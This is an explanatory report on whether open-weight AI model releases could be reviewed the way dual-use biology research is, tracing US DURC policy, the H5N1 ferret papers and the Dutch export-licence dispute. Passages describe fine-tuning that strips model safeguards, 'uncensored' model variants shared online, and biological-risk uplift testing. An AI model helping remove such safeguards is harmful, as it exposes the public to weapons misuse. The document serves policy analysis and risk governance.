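# Reviewing open-weight AI models before release: what oversight of dual-use research can and cannot do

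## Open-weight models, dual-use research and review before publication

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are available for anyone to download, modify and, with enough hardware, run. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all released such models, and none of them can recall the files. Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. Some experiments done for good medical reasons yield results that could also help someone start an outbreak, so reviewers sometimes weigh the danger before publication, ask for changes, or limit who may read the details. Policymakers and AI developers now disagree about whether a similar procedure could govern the release of weights.

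The disagreement matters more than it did a few years ago because open-weight models have become much more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimated that on prominent benchmarks the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot concedes that its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims better results on some tasks.

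### What a downloader gets

During training, a program runs a model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights until the outputs are close to what the developers want. A large model has billions of weights, which determine how it responds to a user. A person who opened the file of weights would see only numbers, with no passage on chemistry or French grammar.

Most people use AI over the internet, through a hosted model that stays on the servers of its developer or another provider. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News to think of a model as a helper. With a closed model, a company controls the customer's dealings with the helper, while with an open-weight model the customer takes the helper home. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes Toby Shevlane's work on "structured access", in which people use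 a model through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. Anthropic used these powers when it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm.

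A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over who runs, changes and copies it. In a 2024 report on widely available weights, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, set out what downloaders gain. They can run the model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential data to anyone, but the developer also cannot see what they do with it. They can also change the model, mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. A team might use fine-tuning to add a language that the developer neglected or to fit the model to legal drafting, but fine-tuning can also strip out safeguards. Downloaders can also copy the weights and pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a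 file-sharing system in which users' computers exchange pieces of a file directly, so no single party controls its spread.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. Most AI developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch without these. Some developers also attach conditions to use. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, which suggests that a licence may do little to control use once the weights are public. Reviewers also have to run and test a model to learn what it can do, whereas a programmer can work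 out much of what software does by reading its source code.

### From internal model to public download

Several intermediate arrangements lie between a model that never leaves the company and one that anybody can download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". The table follows the version that Bengio and colleagues give, but adds hosted access for selected partners only and downloads for approved applicants. OpenAI started GPT-5.6 with selected partners in June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

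| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted, selected partners | Use the model online, if approved | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at first |
| Hosted application | Use it through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted, with a programming interface (API) | Build it into their own software by sending it requests | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
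| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt a version that stays on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Gated download | Hold the weights, after the developer has approved them | Meta's first LLaMA model |
| Public download | Hold, change and copy the weights, whoever they are | DeepSeek's R1 |

A few developers go beyond the last row of the table and also publish data and code, as the BigScience project did with BLOOM, though with restrictions on use.

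These steps differ greatly in how easily a developer can reverse them. A developer can move a hosted model back up the table at any time, or hold it where it is. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The developer loses this control at the step from hosted fine-tuning to the first download of any kind. Even a gated download depends on every recipient keeping the file private. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and by early March the press was reporting that the weights had leaked. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

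### Review, consultation and tiers

Dual-use research is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm. Taken literally, this definition covers much of science, so until July 2026 US policy singled out a narrow class of life-sciences work, called dual-use research of concern (DURC), for extra oversight. A new policy then replaced it (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

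Pre-publication review assesses the risk of misuse before results or weights become public, and it can change what is released. It differs from ordinary peer review, in which other scientists judge whether the work is sound. Sound research can still be harmful to publish, and the United States Government (2026) now suggests that journal editors consider giving some biology manuscripts a more stringent check than peer review provides. Pre-publication consultation is the voluntary form, in which the author seeks advice before release but keeps the decision. For example, an AI company might show a model to outside biologists, consider their advice, and then publish on its own judgement. A process that let the biologists block the release would be stronger than consultation.

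Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, sketch three possible verdicts on releasing a model's weights. The developer itself sorts its models into green, yellow and red zones. It releases a green-zone model in full, provided that the risk stays acceptable even for versions that others have maliciously altered. It restricts or staggers the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspends the release of a red-zone one. The yellow zone is hard to apply to open-weight models, because the usual controls for moderate risk, such as identity checks on users and filters on inputs and outputs, work only while the developer still holds the weights.

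Tiered access means giving users different levels of access depending on who they are and how risky the material is. Vetted researchers might hold the weights, for instance, while everyone else uses a hosted version. Staged release, which is easily confused with tiered access, means widening access over time, often until everyone has the model. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 was staged. According to a framework that Z.AI co-wrote, security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got hosted access, and the company published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this one ends any tiers, because everyone can get the model after the last stage. Most proposals for lasting tiers leave the developer to run them, whereas *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* gives the job to regulators.

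### A risky paper and risky weights

How far biology's procedures could carry over to AI depends on how much a dangerous paper resembles a dangerous model. The main difference is that a paper is a description, while model weights are a working tool. Readers of a paper learn that something is possible and roughly how the authors did it, but they still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to repeat it. Much of that skill is what scientists call tacit knowledge, which never gets into print. Someone running a model can describe a failed attempt, ask what went wrong, and keep asking.

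*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model in August 2025. The test covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The score does not prove that a beginner with the model would succeed in the lab, but it suggests that some of the kind of knowledge papers leave out is present in files that anyone can download.

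Every reader of a paper needs their own expertise to use it, but people who use open weights can also rely on the skills of others. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of users: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to those of an AI company. The interaction between these groups matters most, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without knowing how the team did it. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, under a common name for versions altered to stop refusing requests, though many may be small or weak models. The largest models still need substantial computing power to run, and more to fine-tune, so for now the risk from them comes mainly from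 well-funded actors. Users who get a good explanation of a laboratory procedure from a model also still need a laboratory to carry it out.

The analogy with biology is weakest when it comes to editing. An editor who worries about a paper's methods section can ask for it to be shortened without losing the main finding. A reviewer cannot remove a section from finished weights in this way, and the same capabilities may make the model useful to both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. The nearest equivalent is filtering hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. They warn that it may also remove some beneficial capabilities, while Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks. These claims are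 compatible, since the losses to expect are in neighbouring subjects such as legitimate biology. Filtering also has gaps, because a user can give the model the missing information and researchers do not yet know well which texts give rise to which abilities. A reviewer who first sees the model the week before release and asks for filtering is asking the company to train it again, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Reviewers who want to request edits, rather than only approve or reject a model, would therefore have to start before training does.

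Neither a published paper nor an open-weight model can be fully withdrawn. A journal can retract a paper, but copies remain and readers still know the method. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. In this respect, open-weight models differ more from hosted models than from papers. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can repair the model for every user at once, but nobody can oblige people who downloaded an open-weight model to install a repair.

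### Three views and four questions

People disagree about whether anyone besides the developer should have a say before weights become public, and about what that could achieve. Supporters of review want assessors to examine the riskiest models before anyone can download them, with the power to ask for changes, a delay or a refusal. Supporters of tiered access, including Özcan and colleagues, would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with wider access for some models and users than for others. Supporters of free publication think developers should not need anyone's approval. They can point to a letter of July 2026 in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need capable models too. The letter opposes a ban, so a company could sign it and still accept some testing.

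Much of the disagreement is about facts. The first question is whether tests before release can show what a model will do after other people have altered its weights. If they cannot, reviewers are judging something other than what people will use. The second is what anyone can still control after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at that point but argues that some chokepoints remain. The third is whether holding back one model matters when others publish comparable ones. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, the internet and other tools. It is harder than it looks, because many small additions can add up to a large one. The last question is who has the authority to require a review. The US executive order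 that preceded GPT-5.6's restricted launch asks companies to submit their models voluntarily, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

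## How dual-use research in biology is reviewed

In the United States, oversight of dual-use biology is mostly a condition of federal funding. Scientists planning certain kinds of work at institutions that take government money must tell a committee about it and follow an agreed plan, which may limit what they publish. The government has rewritten the rules several times since 2012, and since July 2026 it has refused to fund some experiments.

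### From the Fink report to a federal policy

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the review system back to a 2004 National Research Council report, usually called the Fink report. The report set out the risks of dual-use biology and recommended reviewing "experiments of concern". The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, then helped establish the label "dual-use research of concern".

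NSABB gives advice when the government asks for it. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board had reviewed only six manuscripts since 2004. Carrie Wolinetz of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) explained that a worried author would email an NIH policy office, which could pass the manuscript to internal and interagency groups, and these might then bring in the board. She expected this to happen extremely rarely. Two of the six manuscripts described the H5N1 bird flu experiments of 2011, and the dispute over them led to a list of questions for judging risky papers. Reviewers ask whether the paper contains new information that someone could misuse or exposes a weakness in public health defences, how soon anyone could exploit it, and whether the public might misunderstand it.

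The first government-wide policy followed in March 2012. According to HHS, the US health department, the policy had federal agencies regularly review the research they funded or conducted, and the review was limited to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) then gave universities their own role in the process.

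### One project, step by step

Suppose that a virologist at an American university has a federal grant to study highly pathogenic bird flu, and that her experiments might change which animals the virus can infect. Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, she made the first assessment herself. Her virus was on the list of 15, along with Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin, so she had to notify her university's review committee. She also had to give her own opinion on whether the work could reasonably be expected to have any of these seven effects:

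- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it, without a clinical or agricultural reason
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating a listed agent that no longer exists in nature

The committee needed at least five members, and anyone who worked on the project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside. A university could create a new committee, use its existing biosafety committee or go to an outside one, including a commercial one. The members checked the virologist's answers and decided whether her project met the definition of DURC. A project met it if one could reasonably anticipate results that others could directly misapply, posing a significant threat with broad consequences.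 If a project involved a listed virus and a listed effect but didn't meet the definition, the university only had to report that finding to the agency funding the work.

If the committee decided that the project was DURC, the virologist could not begin the work until the agency had approved a risk mitigation plan. The committee weighed the expected benefits against the risks and then drafted the plan. The university had 30 days to notify the agency and 90 days to send the draft, and the agency had to finalize the plan within 60 days of receiving it. The committee then reviewed the plan at least once a year. The agency could also overrule a committee that had found no cause for concern. A university that broke the rules risked losing the grant and other federal funding for life sciences. The U.S. Government stressed that the DURC label did not generally mean that scientists should abandon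 the work or keep it secret.

The review process depended on investigators recognizing that their work might qualify. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies that few faculty members in his own well-regarded department knew much about NSABB or DURC. His evidence was anecdotal, but a 2008 paper cited at one of the committee's meetings also found that few scientists had thought about dual-use risks. Several speakers criticized the lists as both too broad and too narrow, because much work on the 15 agents is harmless and a dangerous experiment may involve none of them.

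### What can happen to the results

The mitigation plan also covered communication, so the virologist and the agency could agree before the first experiment on how she would report her findings. The plan could address a paper's content, timing and circulation. The table lists the main options, from most open to most closed, with the closest equivalent of each for an AI model.

| Option | For a paper | For a model's weights |
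|---|---|---|
| Publish | The full paper appears | Public download |
| Delay | The authors wait before publishing | Hosted access first, weights later |
| Edit | The authors cut sensitive details | Filter the training data and train again |
| Restrict circulation | Only approved readers see the details | Gated download, or hosted access for approved users |
| Withhold | The authors keep some or all of the findings private | Internal use only |
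| Classify | Only people with security clearance may see the work | The same restriction, applied to the weights |

Scientists have used options between full publication and classification, but without a settled procedure. *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (Imperiale and Relman, 2017) mentions a team that found what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. The team published its discovery but withheld the genetic sequence. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) reported that the government could classify a project or end its funding if milder measures seemed inadequate.

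Journals have been reluctant to edit papers for security or restrict who reads them. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that in 2012 its editors decided, as a general policy, not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. He argued that other scientists cannot check a result or build on it without the key data. He also doubted that restricted circulation could work, because someone would have to hold the data and choose the readers, and a university would struggle to keep the material confidential. *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. The papers may all have been safe to publish, but Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argued that editors and reviewers lack the training to identify dual-use research of concern.

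### Open or classified

The middle options are weak partly because of NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985. It forbids restrictions on the conduct or reporting of federally funded fundamental research unless the government has classified the work or a statute provides otherwise. "Fundamental research" means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. Imperiale and Relman conclude that the United States must either classify information from such research or let it circulate without restriction.

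The directive grew out of the 1982 Corson report, by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee argued that the country would gain more security from scientific achievement than from secrecy, but it also described narrow "gray areas" in which limits short of classification made sense. Work fell into these areas if it had dual uses, could soon have a military application, and would give an adversary a new short-term advantage. The committee suggested, among other measures, that researchers voluntarily limit circulation of such work, but the directive has no such middle category.

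Classification is poorly suited to most biology. Most of the US agencies that fund life sciences do not support classified research, and scientists work in open laboratories with foreign colleagues. Officials can therefore seldom use classification, their one strong power, and openness is the default. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and information to foreigners, add little restriction. Lawyers who advised the National Academies pointed out that the Commerce Department's export rules exempt published information, so a scientist can free unclassified, unrestricted results from those rules by publishing them.

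Imperiale and Relman want to restore the middle category. They propose a standing group of scientists, security specialists and members of the public, which would decide what to hold back and who may see it. They accept that nobody can control information completely, but think that even a temporary delay is better than immediate access for everyone. Other participants in the National Academies' discussions replied that it would be better to work on countermeasures than on secrecy, and that other countries now fund and publish research with the same potential for misuse. A delay therefore helps only if defenders use the time, and only until someone else publishes the same result.

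### Why control sits at the funding stage

A funding agency can attach conditions to a grant and withdraw the money if the scientist ignores them, but it has much less power over a finished manuscript. NSABB conceded in 2016 that access to findings is hard to limit once a study is complete, particularly if the work took place in an open academic setting. Many scientists now post papers on public preprint servers before any journal has seen them. If the government tried to use export controls to restrict privately generated results more broadly, it could face free-speech lawsuits. It has won such cases so far, though sometimes narrowly.

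After the H5N1 dispute, officials focused on funding decisions. HHS began to require a department-level review before funding work likely to produce certain bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals. In 2017 the White House recommended that departments set up reviews for a wider group of enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies and sorted research into two categories. Category 1 replaced the old rules on dual-use research of concern, with a much longer list of pathogens and toxins and nine experimental outcomes instead of seven. Category 2 covered work likely to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading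 immunity in ways that could seriously threaten the public. It also included extinct or eradicated pathogens, such as the smallpox virus. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) assigned review of Category 1 research to the funding agency alone and added a review by the agency's parent department for Category 2.

The department's reviewers had to come from offices that did not report directly to the head of the agency that might fund the project. They had to consider whether a less risky method could answer the question equally well, and whether the scientists would communicate the results responsibly. Agencies judged a proposal's scientific merit first and asked for the full risk assessment only if they were considering funding it, so nobody had to write a mitigation plan for a proposal already rejected on merit.

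The 2024 policy also covered computational work, which earlier policies had largely missed. Imperiale and Relman had illustrated the problem with a 2005 paper on the deliberate contamination of milk with botulinum toxin, which presented a theoretical model and involved no laboratory work. People who do this kind of research often work outside the places that biosafety committees routinely oversee. The U.S. Government responded with voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research (research done wholly by computation), regardless of who funded it, if it could lead to "potential dual-use computational models directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Institutions were to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share its results and datasets.

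Of all these rules, that paragraph comes closest to a review of AI models before release, but it was only advice. Its wording also fits a specialized tool for designing proteins or viruses better than it fits a general chatbot that helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure.

People who would have to apply the 2024 policy expected it to be hard to use. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff. Participants supported the policy's aims but complained of undefined terms and a lack of practical guidance, and they expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. The organizers invited the participants, so they may not represent everyone the policy covers. The policy had also not yet taken effect, so their concerns were not based on experience applying it.

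The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Accounts differ on what happened to the policy. Gillum and colleagues write that the order rescinded it, while the University of Georgia told researchers in *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* that it had taken effect on schedule. ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, writes on its page *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* that the order directed agencies to revise or replace the policy. ASPR's account fits later events best, because the government did not formally replace the policy until July 2026.

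### The funding ban of July 2026

"Gain-of-function" can describe routine laboratory methods that give an organism a new or stronger property, as well as attempts to make a pathogen more dangerous. The United States Government's 2026 policy targets the second kind. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes that closely follow the 2014 list, and the work must also be capable of causing significant harm to society. The policy drops the list of 15 agents, so a project with any biological agent can qualify. Under the 2014 rules, the virologist could go ahead with an approved plan, but now a project that meets the definition gets no federal money. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, and for research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern.

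Projects that might meet the definition, called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive funding after a new body has reviewed them. The policy calls it an independent third-party review body, although federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body examines the risk-benefit assessment and the mitigation plan, which must now show how the scientists will keep their work out of the banned category. It should normally make its recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days.

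Each year the new body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which investigators say that their work is not covered. This addresses a weakness of the earlier system, in which a committee might never learn of a risky project if the scientist failed to recognize the risk. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognize and report such work can result in up to five years of ineligibility for federal life sciences funding.

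Agencies had 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to issue guidance. In July 2026, the NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already paused would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements.

Federal oversight largely does not cover privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must look for privately funded work of this kind and report it, but the government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever pays for it, would take new legislation.

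The new policy mostly exempts computational research. Scientists may use federal money to develop models and software, and even to design novel biological agents on a computer, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent based on that work. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described this approach as an alternative to banning the use of AI in hazardous biology. The White House's science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The new policy contains no equivalent of the 2024 advice that institutions assess dual-use models.

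Some review of publication remains, but no federal body has to approve a manuscript. A mitigation plan can require scientists to notify a journal before they submit a paper, or limit how they share information. If a journal asks, authors must explain in their cover letter what precautions they took and what their institution's committee decided. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Stricter checks by journals have only been suggested. In its summary of the policy, the United States Government wrote that it did not intend to impede publication.

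### Which parts have a counterpart in AI

An AI company could copy much of this procedure. Its developers could assess their own model, a committee could check their answers, and both could agree on a plan before training began. The company could also apply the rule on unexpected results by testing the model during training, then stopping and reporting if it showed a dangerous ability that nobody had predicted. Independence would be harder to secure, because a rule against reviewers with a direct financial interest would exclude much of the staff at a company whose employees own shares. Such a company would probably need an outside committee, which the 2014 policy allowed.

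It is harder to decide what should trigger a review of an AI model. A virologist can check her virus against a list, but a general-purpose model has no comparable ingredient to check. The closest substitute is a list of dangerous things the model might help people do, with tests for each. Review rules in biology moved in this direction in 2026, when the list of agents was dropped and the outcomes were kept. Complaints about the 2024 policy suggest that such a change can lead to disagreement, even among people with the same training, about what a broad definition includes.

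A company that trains its models with private money has no counterpart to the funding agency. It is much like a private laboratory without federal grants, which the government can encourage but cannot penalize by withdrawing funds. If AI companies adopted the biologists' committees and plans without some other source of pressure, oversight would be voluntary, however detailed the paperwork.

Some biological oversight does not depend on grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping rules, some binding and some advisory. The binding ones include the select agent regulations, which control who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. American policy thus treats a dangerous virus much more strictly than a paper about it. Model weights resemble both, because they are as easy to copy as a paper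 but are also a working tool. Lawmakers who saw them as closer to the virus could require a licence to hold them, but nobody can lock up and account for every copy of a published file as a laboratory can with its samples.

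## What happened when risky results were held back

Reviewers have rarely tried to hold back a finished biology paper, and authors and editors have usually been free to ignore them. In 2005 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) examined a paper on the reconstruction of the influenza virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918. According to the National Academies, the board approved publication but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* printed the paper without them. The same year, a letter from a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services led the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to postpone a theoretical paper on botulinum toxin in milk, which reporters had already received under embargo. After the Academy's representatives met officials to hear their concerns, its council published the paper as originally accepted, with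 a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts.

By 2011 Alberts was the editor of *Science*, and NSABB was about to make its first recommendation that journals leave out part of a paper.

### The two H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Public health officials feared that it might start to. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use in place of people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

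Several bodies had examined Fouchier's project before it began. NIH, which funded it, assessed the proposal with HHS and outside experts, and the Dutch environment ministry licensed the genetic modification. But the Dutch safety assessment did not consider whether the research was desirable or whether the results should be published, according to a 2012 letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*. NIH asked NSABB about publication only when the work was finished.

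The board saw a benefit in the papers, because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but it feared that the details would allow others to make such a virus. In November 2011 it advised both journals to publish the findings without those details, so that governments would learn that H5N1 could cause a pandemic but the papers would not explain how to make the virus. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

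Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board could only advise and had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. The authors accepted the cuts under protest. In January 2012, they and 37 colleagues also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

### No way to share the missing details

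Alberts told WNYC Studios that *Science* would omit the method and the exact mutations only if the government could show it had a way to get these details to people who needed them to protect the public. A virologist who was merely curious would not qualify. Someone therefore had to decide who qualified, keep the full text secure and send it to laboratories abroad, including in countries where H5N1 was endemic.

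Officials looked for a legal way to give the details only to scientists with a need to know, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that they failed. One obstacle was probably NSDD-189, which has no category between classified and open research. Another was geography, since one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the information. Alberts said on 17 February 2012 that many people in government had worked hard on the problem but had failed (AFP, *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy*, 2012).

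He was speaking on the last day of a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, which the Dutch and American governments had requested. The authors presented unpublished data at the meeting and clarified some of their claims. By the end, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries favoured full publication. The authors then revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked NSABB to review them again.

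### Why the board changed its mind

The board met on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned the authors, heard from flu specialists and journal editors, and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

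NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes how eighteen people who had read the same manuscripts disagreed about whether one of them, Fouchier's, was dangerous. The majority thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as dangerous as the strain he had started with, and that his paper would enable misuse in the near term. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowledge of the mutations could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccines. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, and that the existing surveillance system could not spot a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

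The official reasons for the reversal were a lower estimate of the risk, a higher estimate of the benefit, and a fear that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said redaction had proved unworkable because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on." His account fits the timing, since the government had given up on restricted circulation six weeks before the vote. It also fits the board's findings, in which both sides called for a mechanism to share sensitive results with people who legitimately needed them.

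The vote is weak evidence that full publication was the best option, because in practice the board was choosing between publishing nearly everything and publishing nothing. Some members of the majority might have preferred restricted circulation if anyone had been able to run it.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, five months after the board's first advice, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, almost seven months after it. In that time, the reviewers got clearer papers and a public debate, and the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research, but the reviewers did not get the secrecy they had asked for. Fouchier had also announced his main result two months before the board's first advice, so even perfect redaction could have protected only the details.

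### The Dutch demand for an export licence

The American dispute surprised the Dutch government. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, recalls that officials saw an export licence as their only instrument. European Union rules against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons require a licence to export certain pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, or technical data about them. The government decided that sending Fouchier's manuscript to a journal in the United States counted as such an export.

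Fouchier at first refused to apply for a Dutch export licence to publish his H5N1 study. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said, as quoted in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a report from CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $100,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He soon applied for the licence under protest.

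The minister responsible, Henk Bleker, granted the licence on 27 April 2012. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that he had weighed freedom of research against health and safety, and had considered NSABB's new advice and the American decision to follow it. Fouchier said a refusal would have been "strange" by then. Unlike NSABB, the Dutch government could have forbidden publication, but it ruled on the licence after the Americans had already settled the matter.

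Erasmus Medical Center went to court over the principle, arguing that the European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court rejected this argument in September 2013. The court held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal, that judges should read the exemptions narrowly, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. Fouchier complained that hundreds of papers a year would now need permits across the EU. He noted that the ruling did not affect his planned work on H7N9, a newer bird flu that had killed 43 people in China, because the virus was not on the European list.

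In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled the ruling. It found that the medical center had no case to bring, since it had applied for and received the licence. The Dutch government took the outcome as a vindication, but van der Bruggen thought the legal basis for licensing publications was still unclear. He seems to be right, because the annulment removed the only judgment on whether the exemption for basic research applied.

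In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), three Dutch cabinet members told parliament that the country had no policy for handling dual-use research at any stage, from the funding application to publication. The government had in effect improvised with export control, which was available because it already existed for shipments of pathogens. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, objected that export licences were meant for tangible items on a list, not for manuscripts. Lawmakers who try to use export rules to control model weights can expect a similar argument about what the rules cover.

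### Botulinum toxin, horsepox and cryptography

In 2013, scientists at California's health department decided on their own to withhold the sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin. Researchers later established that existing antitoxins could block the toxin after all, which removed the main reason for secrecy.

Of the attempts described here to hold back biological results, this one came closest to working as intended. The researchers could announce the discovery and warn doctors without publishing the sequence, and they controlled the information for a time. But they had overestimated the danger, and while the sequence was private, other scientists had less information for checking that estimate. The people best placed to find a treatment may also need the withheld information.

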